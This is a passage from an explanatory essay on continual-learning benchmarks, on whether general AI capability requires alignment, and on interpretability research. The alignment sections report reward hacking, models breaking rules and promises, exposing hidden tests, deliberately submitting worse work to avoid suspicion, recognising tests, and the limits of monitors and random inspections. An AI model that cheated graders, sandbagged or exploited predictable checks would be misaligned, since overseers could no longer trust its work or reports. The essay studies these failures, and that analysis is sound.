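In principle, we can easily test Lambert's prediction by letting a model work through a series of related problems, with its whole history in the input, and seeing whether it improves. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) did this in six domains: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease outbreaks, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. Each domain contains hidden regularities that a system can discover only by doing the work, and two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic.

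In the database task, a model answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The model can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. A new analyst would start slowly but be quick by the end of the week. Halfway through the task, the table names and formats change, so the model has to discard some of what it has learned.

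A high score alone wouldn't show learning, because a strong model might do well from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. Their measure of learning is

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system's average gain over the six tasks was roughly 25%.

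The simplest system kept the full history in the model's input. Another gave the model a notepad to update as it worked. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE revises a playbook after each problem. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows.

| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with notepad | Gain with other systems |
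|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats systems designed to manage memory, which holds for the best results but not for every model. Mem0 matched the full history on GPT-5.4, although its overall score was lower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more with the notepad. The margins of error run from about 3 to 9 points, so some of these differences may be chance. ACE was clearly poor value. It cost $62.80 a run, compared with $18.40 for the full history with the same model, and produced less than half the gain.

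This result gives Lambert some support, since the method that simply gave the model more context did best. It also supports Patel's complaint that summaries leave out what matters. But even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible gain, though the maximum is a perfect score, which a person might not have come close to either. Models often kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In the disease task, which experts had judged learnable, no system found the underlying pattern, and coincidences seem to have misled them. A longer memory wouldn't fix either problem, because the models were drawing the wrong lessons from information they already had.

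The best system learned unevenly. It did well at radio monitoring, where a list is enough to keep track of transmitters that fall silent for long periods. It also quickly learned to predict sales. But experience made hardly any difference in poker, where the model has to work out how its opponents play, or in the software task. Each series had only tens of problems, far short of six months in a job, and Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes the weights.

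In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether AI agents carry lessons from one research project to the next. The agents had half an hour per task to build machine-learning models, for example to forecast electricity use or traffic. Related tasks came in series of three to five. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files throughout a series, while the other started each task afresh. The table gives the gains from keeping them, in points out of 100. The speed score is higher when an agent finds good solutions early.

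| Agent | Final score, fresh start | Gain in speed from experience | Gain in final score from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

Experience helped every agent start faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better results. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies led by 24 points on average, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Most of the lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner, and once Qin and colleagues allowed for the time and quality of that solution, no agent kept an advantage.

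They also gave fresh agents written cards with lessons from earlier experiments. As a control, some agents got cards from an unrelated series of tasks. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the irrelevant cards improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones, so the benefit can't have come mainly from the cards' information about the task. Very specific cards sometimes did harm, in one case leading Sonnet to stick with an inferior type of model.

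The two agents that scored best without prior experience ended up gaining nothing from it, perhaps because they were already close to the best available solution. For this type of work, general skill seems to replace experience. The comparison is limited because most of the results come from a single pair of runs, and because the tasks gave a newcomer everything needed to solve them. The AI accountant could not work out from general skill alone that the bakery's owner pays one supplier in cash.

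AgentCL, a third test from 2026 by Shu and colleagues, arranges coding, research and language problems into controlled sequences to measure whether agents remember earlier work and can combine what they learned from it. Qin and colleagues cite it to support their point that keeping experience doesn't always help.

### Did researchers solve the problem in 2026?

Douglas's prediction has less than a month left, and whether it comes true depends on what counts as satisfying. In their August survey, Hou and colleagues count memory files and libraries of saved skills as continual learning, alongside changes to the weights. By that standard, models had a form of it before the year began, and it has improved since. If Douglas meant that a model could learn a job roughly as a person does, the evidence is against him. In October, the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests agents on realistic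 office work and requires them to pass each level before trying the next, identified continual learning as a key challenge for current agents. The November study of research agents found the same weakness in Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra was not included in the June benchmark or the November study, but its weights are also fixed. Researchers have not yet shown that models that edit their own weights can accumulate many lessons. In December 2025, Patel expected progress to be gradual and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. That prediction has so far held up better than Douglas's.

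Cost may also keep models from learning on the job, even once researchers know how to make them do it. Patel explained why in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* in August 2026. A server runs a large model efficiently only if it handles many requests at once with the same weights. By his rough calculation, DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400. A user with a private set of weights and only one request at a time might waste over 99% of the computing power. A bank with thousands of employees could afford its own version of the model, but a bakery would have to rely on notes, or on a small low-rank addition to the shared weights if that could hold what the model had learned.

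Patel still held in August that an AI couldn't do whole jobs as well as people if it could carry only written notes from one session to the next. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. AI's successes in mathematics persuaded him, because he thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics at which models excel. Researchers can check whether a new training method works by measuring the result, and they don't much mind if nobody understands why it works. He thinks AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months.

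This reverses part of what Patel wrote in 2025, when he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities could discover how to build a human-like learner. He still holds the rest of that view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor", and that poor learning still makes models less productive. But he no longer assumes that people have to fix poor learning before AI can transform research, which brings him close to what the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told him in 2025.

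The new view requires a good way to measure progress in learning. One measure Patel suggests is how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Astra already beats most people on a version of that test that uses small puzzle games, but it still can't work as his editor. Evidently, a model can learn very quickly within a session without learning anything lasting. An automated researcher could measure lasting learning directly, but a trial of how well a model learns a real job over six months takes six months, even if a thousand trials run at once. Researchers could simulate the job instead, but they would then have to show that the simulation includes whatever makes the real job hard to learn.

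### Which work needs lasting learning?

Work seems to need no lasting learning when the task comes with everything the worker has to know, or when the worker can look it up in time. Proving a theorem is the clearest case, because the statement is complete and the proof's correctness doesn't depend on who asked for it. Much programming is similar if the tests are good. Patel's tax return is another example, even though it involves many emails, because an AI can read the rules, request the missing invoices and finish within a week. The AI has to learn things along the way, but it needs to remember them only until the task is done.

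Other work depends on local facts that someone can write down, such as how a company's database records prices. A model needs memory for this, but written notes can serve as that memory. Current systems use their notes rather badly, as the benchmarks show, and are poor at noticing when a note is out of date. The results don't suggest that notes can never work, though. A firm can also help by having someone maintain the notes, as many firms already do for new employees.

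Lasting learning is most likely to be needed in jobs where people recognise good work but can't say what makes it good. A video editor learns to sense when a particular audience gets bored. A biologist learns what a real macrophage looks like under her own laboratory's stain. Examples may teach some of what instructions can't. If the biologist put fifty labelled slides in the input, a model might learn to recognise macrophages well enough without any change to its weights. But an editor's sense of an audience comes from hundreds of small reactions over months, and it would be hard to choose fifty examples that conveyed it. Physical skills are even harder to pass on as text, so the saxophone is a fair comparison for them.

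We don't know how much of the economy falls into this last group. Patel's experience suggests that it includes parts of many ordinary jobs, while Greenblatt thinks other weaknesses matter more for most tasks. Whether AGI requires lasting learning also depends on how AGI is defined. In December 2025 Patel suggested defining it as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. On that definition, lasting learning looks like an engineering prerequisite unless notes and examples get much better. A definition that counts tasks instead of jobs is easier to meet without lasting learning, since companies can divide up the work. Mowshowitz points out that if models didn't fit into existing jobs, companies would build around what the models can do. For example, Patel could have a model make the first cut of every episode and keep one editor who knows the audience to finish them all.

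## Does a system have to be aligned before it can be generally capable?

Some people think general capability requires alignment because they expect a model that cuts corners to work too poorly to count as general. Cutting corners is harder for a company to plan around than a known weakness like forgetting, since the model may do it only where nobody checks. Opponents point out that models have become far more capable and still cheat. The two sides often have different amounts of alignment in mind.

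### How a text predictor became an assistant

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could write fluent prose after pretraining alone. But when a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable prediction of what would come next, since such a line on a web page might well belong to a list of exercises, but it didn't help a user who wanted an explanation.

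Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce answers the second model scored highly. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

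GPT-3 did better when the prompt included a few worked examples, but people still preferred InstructGPT to it 71% of the time. GPT-3 therefore already had much of the ability, and the training let people use it just by asking. So being useful took some alignment, but only a modest amount. The contractors judged short answers that they could read in full. InstructGPT also followed bad instructions more faithfully, and it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for it.

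The argument is stronger for agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. A coding agent that deletes a failing test hasn't repaired the program, and its customer will probably find out. Developers lose money on such agents, so they have a commercial reason to fix them. Kriuk writes that building, aligning and operating a frontier model in 2026 takes orders of magnitude more people than a narrow model did in 2016. The comparison is a little unfair, since the frontier model does the work of many narrow ones, but it suggests that companies already treat alignment as part of making the product. However, they have a commercial reason to fix only the failures that customers notice.

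### Intelligence without good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that capability doesn't require alignment. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Skill at achieving goals doesn't determine which final goals an agent has, so a superhuman planner could in principle care only about calculating more digits of pi.

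Bostrom allowed for exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns only what is possible. It doesn't predict which goals a given training method will produce, and it would still be true if every method in use reliably produced helpful systems. It is also unclear whether language models have final goals at all, since their behaviour varies so much with context. The thesis therefore refutes the claim that a generally capable system must be aligned by its nature, but it leaves open whether developers can build such a system with their present methods and without improving alignment.

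In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2026), Morgan S recalls that Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, addressed that engineering question in 2016. Christiano thought people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, he wrote, we wouldn't know how to align it, and building it wouldn't necessarily teach us. Developers have since learned, while building language models, how to make them follow ordinary requests, but they have had less success with models that understand a request and cheat anyway.

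### When the score rises and the books get worse

Through reward hacking, training can raise a system's score while making it worse at its job. Suppose developers train the AI accountant on a month of the bakery's books that contains 20 discrepancies, and give it 60 minutes. Tracing a discrepancy to its cause takes six minutes, while posting a "miscellaneous" entry that forces the ledgers to agree takes one. The grader can't tell these apart, so it awards a point for every discrepancy that disappears. For the bakery's owner, each traced discrepancy is worth one point, each disguised one is worth minus one because nobody will look for it again, and each one left open is worth zero.

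| Traced | Disguised | Left open | Grader's score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

Each row uses the full hour. Training moves the system towards the bottom row, which scores twice as much as honest work and leaves the owner worse off than if she had hired nobody. A more capable system might discover the trick sooner. But if it became fast enough to trace a discrepancy in three minutes, it could clear all 20 honestly and would gain nothing by cheating. Greater capability can therefore increase or reduce reward hacking, depending on whether it improves the honest method or the dishonest one.

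A system can hack its reward without any concept of reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a well-known video game boat that went round in circles because that earned points. He distinguishes this from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would score highly and acts accordingly. A reward-seeker may behave well. For example, it might notice that it could write the expected test results straight into its code, conclude that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the problem properly instead. Meinke worries about what the same model does when it expects no grader, or a careless one.

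### How often models cheat

Gray Swan, a startup that tests the security of AI systems, reported how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). The table gives the rates for five models.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

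The worst result in this table belongs to a model from Google's cheaper Flash line, which cheated almost eight times as often as Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If capability itself produced cheating, the flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic should be near the bottom instead. The stronger models may cheat less because their developers trained them better, because they can more often finish the task honestly, or because they recognise more of the scenarios as tests. The tracker's results don't show which explanation is right.

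One developer's models can also look very different in different tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 the evaluation group METR detected a higher cheating rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Sol had put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden set of tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, also from OpenAI, cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios, but that was a different test, so the results don't prove that OpenAI reduced cheating between the two models.

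Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in cybersecurity exercises, counting any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Every frontier model it tested tried to cheat without being prompted to (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. These models had evidently understood their instructions, so better comprehension would not have stopped them. Their behaviour is the clearest evidence that capability can advance faster than alignment.

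### Does the model serve the user or the grader?

A model that tries to please its grader behaves exactly like one that tries to help its user, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy's documents described a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader favoured one style of code and users liked the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did programming tasks that mentioned none of this. If each copy wrote in the style it had learned its grader favoured, the model was following the grader.

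The researchers used documents because a capable model might not believe such claims in a prompt, or might recognise them as a test and choose the answer that made it look good. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method generally identified whom each model was trained to please, although it did worse with the model trained to please users.

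They applied it to four stages of the reinforcement learning run that produced OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew as the run went on. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the grader's influence grew only because later versions had become more responsive to anything they read.

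A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. When the model read that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, an early version broke its promise 40% of the time and the late version 87%. When it read the reverse, the rates were 24% and 9%. More training had made the model more likely to keep its promise when it expected the grader to reward honesty, and much less likely when it didn't. An ordinary honesty test, in which the grader obviously rewards honesty, might show only the improvement.

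Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The researchers compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to hack its reward. On one coding choice, changing what the models believed the grader preferred shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the reward-hacking version's by 86. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

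The o3 results come from unfinished versions, and safety training may weaken the effect in released models. The trend was also uncertain on some of the coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such effect when the same method is applied to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That study was a course project, and Olmo's training may have been too light or too narrow to produce reward-seeking. Still, the result counts against Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, at least if he means all of them.

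### Why training might spread the habit

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework appears in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They want researchers to be able to test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject, and they checked the framework against several training pipelines.

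One such pressure may be variety in training. *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see why this might happen, suppose, as a simplification, that training rewards 1,000 attempts. If all of them are bookkeeping tasks, the miscellaneous-entry trick can be reinforced on up to 1,000 attempts. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, the trick helps with only one kind, so it is reinforced on about ten. The habit of asking what the grader will check helps with every kind, so it can still be reinforced on all 1,000.

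In the toy model, enough variety in the training tasks makes reward-seeking thoughts dominant, even if they are very rare at the start. The rarer they are, the more variety it takes, and the threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. This is a problem for developers because they also use varied tasks to try to make a model general.

However, sincerely trying to do what the user wants also works across all 100 kinds of task, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has the advantage only where the grader makes mistakes, as it did with the miscellaneous entries, so better graders should reduce the pressure towards it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that such motives will arise, partly because developers can use inoculation prompting. They tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader, so that doing so doesn't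 teach it to disobey. Højmark and colleagues think this helps only partially.

### Checked work and unchecked work

A system can be aligned enough to be useful where somebody checks its results without being aligned enough to be trusted where nobody does. Checking can make up for a good deal of bad motivation. Suppose reviewers now inspect a random share *p* of the AI accountant's entries and deduct five points for every disguised discrepancy they find. In the six minutes it takes to trace one discrepancy and earn one point, the system could disguise six. That pays if

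6 × (1 − 5*p*) > 1

which is true only when *p* is below one-sixth. If reviewers inspect more than a sixth of the entries, honest work scores best, and the company gets accurate books from a system that cares only about its score. But this works only if the inspections are unpredictable. A system that can tell which entries the reviewers will open has every reason to do those honestly and disguise the rest.

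Similarly, Carlsmith's first step in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) is to get an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs. His harder aim is to prevent rogue behaviour on "dangerous inputs", situations in which going rogue could succeed. That would be much worse than false bookkeeping, but developers face the same obstacle in both cases, because they can safely gather evidence only in situations that differ from the ones they worry about.

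On most definitions, a generally capable system needs only enough alignment to be useful when its work is checked. General capability is usually shown by testing, and a thoroughly reward-seeking system could pass every test because its answers would be checked. This is less clear for definitions that require autonomy, such as the "highly autonomous systems" of OpenAI's charter, because a system that needs constant inspection isn't very autonomous. Even so, companies don't require perfect trustworthiness. They employ people who pad their expenses, and they would probably accept a system whose unchecked work was better on average than a person's, even counting the cheating. Alignment would be an engineering prerequisite only if misalignment were bad enough to make the system's unchecked work worthless.

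Misalignment can also prevent developers from using abilities their models have. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If a model held back like this in ordinary work, its developer would have a less useful product than it had paid for and might not realise it.

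Developers have evidently aligned their systems well enough to sell highly capable ones. They have much less evidence that these systems could be trusted without checks. In October 2026, METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed little catastrophic risk mainly because their capabilities were limited. Being trustworthy without checks is therefore a prerequisite for safety rather than for capability, and proposals to delay development until systems meet it are based on the danger of proceeding without it.

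### Do longer tasks make checking harder?

If nobody could check most of the work people want done, a system would have to be much closer to trustworthy to be useful. Some very long work can be checked. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, several programs checked the enormous Riemann proof of November 2026. But few long jobs come with such a program, and a human reviewer has limited time. If one step in a 20-step job is dishonest and she reads ten steps at random, she has a 50% chance of finding it, but with 2,000 steps her chance falls to 0.5%.

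Another model can read all 2,000 steps. AISI's automatic monitor read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions, and the institute tested it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The American standards agency NIST searched agents' records for similar behaviour, including cases where an agent found information about the answer that it wouldn't have in realistic use. Both organisations repeatedly improved their tools and warn that they may have missed some cheating. Monitors can also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless actions will raise about two false alarms in every 2,000-step job, and somebody has to investigate them.

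According to The Decoder, AISI warns that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm, even if they cheat no more often. Reading a model's written reasoning currently helps detect cheating, but Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning on new kinds of reasoning task can make that text increasingly strange. He also proved that developers can't limit this drift without limiting the reward the model can expect to earn. They could accept that loss to keep the reasoning readable, though a company in a close race might not want to. Models also do some reasoning about graders without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic, using a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, found signs of such reasoning in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt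 nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

Researchers could measure how the length of a job affects reviewers' ability to catch cheating by planting known instances in jobs of 20, 200 and 2,000 steps and counting how many the reviewers find. Companies can split long jobs into shorter ones that each end in a check. This works when each part has a result that can be checked on its own, but less well for a research programme or a company's strategy, where each month's work may look sound and the mistake becomes visible only years later.

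## Does anyone have to understand how a model works before it can be made general?

A reviewer who can't check all of a model's work could look at how the model produced it. If researchers could see that the AI accountant had found a discrepancy and hidden it, nobody would have to reread 2,000 entries. Researchers can't reliably see this in a large model, yet companies have built very capable ones. People disagree about whether companies can, or should, keep building more capable models without understanding how they work.

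### Finding concepts in the numbers

As a network processes an input, it calculates many intermediate numbers. Researchers call each unit that produces one a neuron, and the number its activation. The simplest way to interpret a network is to see which inputs give a neuron a high activation. This worked for some neurons in image models. As Amodei recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), researchers found neurons that detected wheels and others that detected cars. They could also trace how the two were connected. A car neuron became active partly when wheel neurons were active for the area below it.

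Most neurons in language models seemed to respond to unrelated words. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. For example, a tiny bookkeeping model with two neurons could store three concepts this way.

| Concept | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
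| Invoice | 1 | 0 |
| Flour | 0 | 1 |
| Van | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Neuron 1 is active for both invoices and vans, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose both neurons have an activation of 2.1. That could mean 2.1 units of "invoice" plus 2.1 units of "flour", or three units of "van". To choose, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations accurately from only a few patterns, which they call features. Here it would pick "van". The method assumes that the model uses the description with the fewest features, but the text might have been about an invoice for flour.

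Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One stood for hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. The company used an AI system to help work out what all the features meant.

### From Dallas to Austin

To explain an answer, researchers must also trace how features affect one another. They call a group of features that work together a circuit. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which the model answers in three steps:

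1. The word "Dallas" activates a Dallas feature.
2. A circuit for "located within" leads from Dallas to a Texas feature, although the question never mentions Texas.
3. Another circuit combines Texas with "capital" and activates Austin.

A model that had memorised Dallas and Austin as a pair would give the same answer. Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing activations while the model runs. If the Texas feature is an intermediate step, suppressing it and activating a California feature should make the model answer Sacramento. If the model had only memorised the pair, the swap should make no difference.

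Changing a single feature can have a large effect. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. An experiment with no effect is harder to interpret. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists "self-repair" as one obstacle. If researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, making the disabled part look less important than it was.

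Researchers can also find patterns that mean nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that their field has the same problem. Several of its methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some experiments that change the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A sensible precaution is to repeat each analysis on an untrained copy of the model and distrust any finding that appears there too.

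Even the sound explanations cover little of a large model. Amodei thinks a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million features would be at most 3% of them. By April 2025 Anthropic had traced by hand only a small number of the millions of circuits he expected to exist. Neither figure measures how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain, since a few common features could matter in most answers. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated in October 2026 that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. These estimates differ partly because naming a feature is much easier than working out everything the network does with it.

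### Building without explaining

Developers don't need to understand how a model works to train it. A training program needs only a measure of error and a way to calculate how changing each weight would affect that error. In the flour example, the program would have moved the weight towards the price on the invoice even if nobody had known what the weight stood for. A program that trains a trillion weights works on the same principle. Developers then judge the model by how well it predicts new text and performs on tests.

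Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes his company's work in much the same way in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks the techniques used in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a predictor on a very large body of data, though from a distance modern AI may look like ordinary software with a separate technique for each ability.

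Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's interpretability research had no commercial value for about its first four years. His account is especially credible because he wants interpretability to matter. Anthropic faced fierce competition during those years, so if understanding its models had helped it build better ones, it would have had a strong incentive to notice.

Measuring a model's errors in pretraining doesn't tell developers what it will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, on OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI's models acquired the abilities anyway, so developers didn't have to predict the abilities to build models that had them.

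### Alchemy and steam engines

Machine learning researchers argued publicly about this in December 2017. When Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading conference in the field, he said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Alchemists worked by trial and error, and Rahimi thought his colleagues had become too willing to accept a method just because it worked. One of his examples was batch norm, a popular technique that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. It works very well, but Rahimi said nobody understood why.

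LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have nearly always built things before anyone could explain them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. Blaming engineers for the missing theory, he wrote, was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", who worked out the physics of heat and energy after Watt had improved the steam engine. LeCun thought theory came later because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it becomes useful.

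He also pointed out that machine learning researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks often worked well, because nobody could guarantee that training would settle on a good solution. The researchers turned to methods that had better proofs but worse results. This is stronger evidence than the steam engine because it concerns neural networks themselves, and the demand for theory seems to have delayed their development.

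Rahimi had asked for less than LeCun supposed. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he answered that the problem was one of teaching rather than theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would help newcomers see why things worked. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Benjamin Recht explained that they wanted controlled experiments like a physicist's and were not asking the field to slow down. So neither side claimed that researchers had to understand neural networks before making them more capable.

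The steam engine is an imperfect comparison. Watt had no theory of heat, but he could have explained what every valve in his engine did. AI developers know exactly how their training program adjusts the weights, but they can't say what most parts of the finished network do. Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He also compares training a model to growing a plant, and plant breeding may be the best precedent for it. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years by keeping seed from the best plants, without knowing what a gene was.

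### What understanding could add

Understanding a model might help developers see why it fails on unfamiliar problems. *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (Belinkov, 2025) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", something between memorising sums and knowing a general method. In a made-up example, 26 + 47, one rule might indicate that the answer ends in 3 and another that it lies between 70 and 80, which leaves only 73. Such a model does well except on sums that its rules don't cover. A developer who knew the rules could look for those sums before customers found them. But a developer could also give the model a calculator without knowing any of the rules.

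Understanding also helps with debugging. In his speech, Rahimi mentioned a training run that had gone wrong after a change in how the software rounded numbers, and took it as a sign that the standard training method was fragile. A colleague then found that the software had rounded 0.999 up to 1. Adam, the training method, kept a running average that gave the old average a weight of 0.999 and each new value a weight of 0.001. After the rounding, new values had no weight, and the program kept dividing by zero. Someone who knew only that training had failed might have spent weeks redesigning the network. The colleague had to understand the training software to find this bug, but did not have to understand the network's features.

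In an Anthropic experiment, one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them made good use of interpretability tools. If other teams succeeded without these tools, the experiment shows that the tools were useful but not that they were necessary.

The case for understanding is stronger where a single error would be disastrous. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a system makes such an error less than once in a million cases, a developer needs to run about three million test cases without seeing the error. The test cases must also resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when customers keep finding new uses. If researchers could show that nothing inside the system could produce the error, fewer tests might be enough. Amodei writes that companies keep AI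 out of some financial and safety-critical work because they can't set limits on its mistakes. He adds that the law sometimes requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions. These are obstacles to using a capable system, and the mortgage rule would apply even if the system never made a mistake.

Few results from 2025 and 2026 show how much interpretability has improved a model. The clearest figure, which the DeepMind team reports, concerns alignment testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's alignment tests, but only because it had become good at recognising tests and then chose the most ethical action. Anthropic researchers found a pattern for "this is a test" by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted that pattern while the model worked, a technique called steering, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

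Steering corrected the test but didn't improve the model. The 8% figure is also uncertain, because changing a network's activations can have side effects, which the team notes are hard to rule out.

The November 2026 experiment in which a model became more accurate by editing its own weights comes closer to an improvement. But the model itself looked for the cause of its errors, so no person had to understand what it found. If developers rely on such methods, AI systems could use interpretability to improve other AI systems while people understand no more than before.

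### Amodei's race

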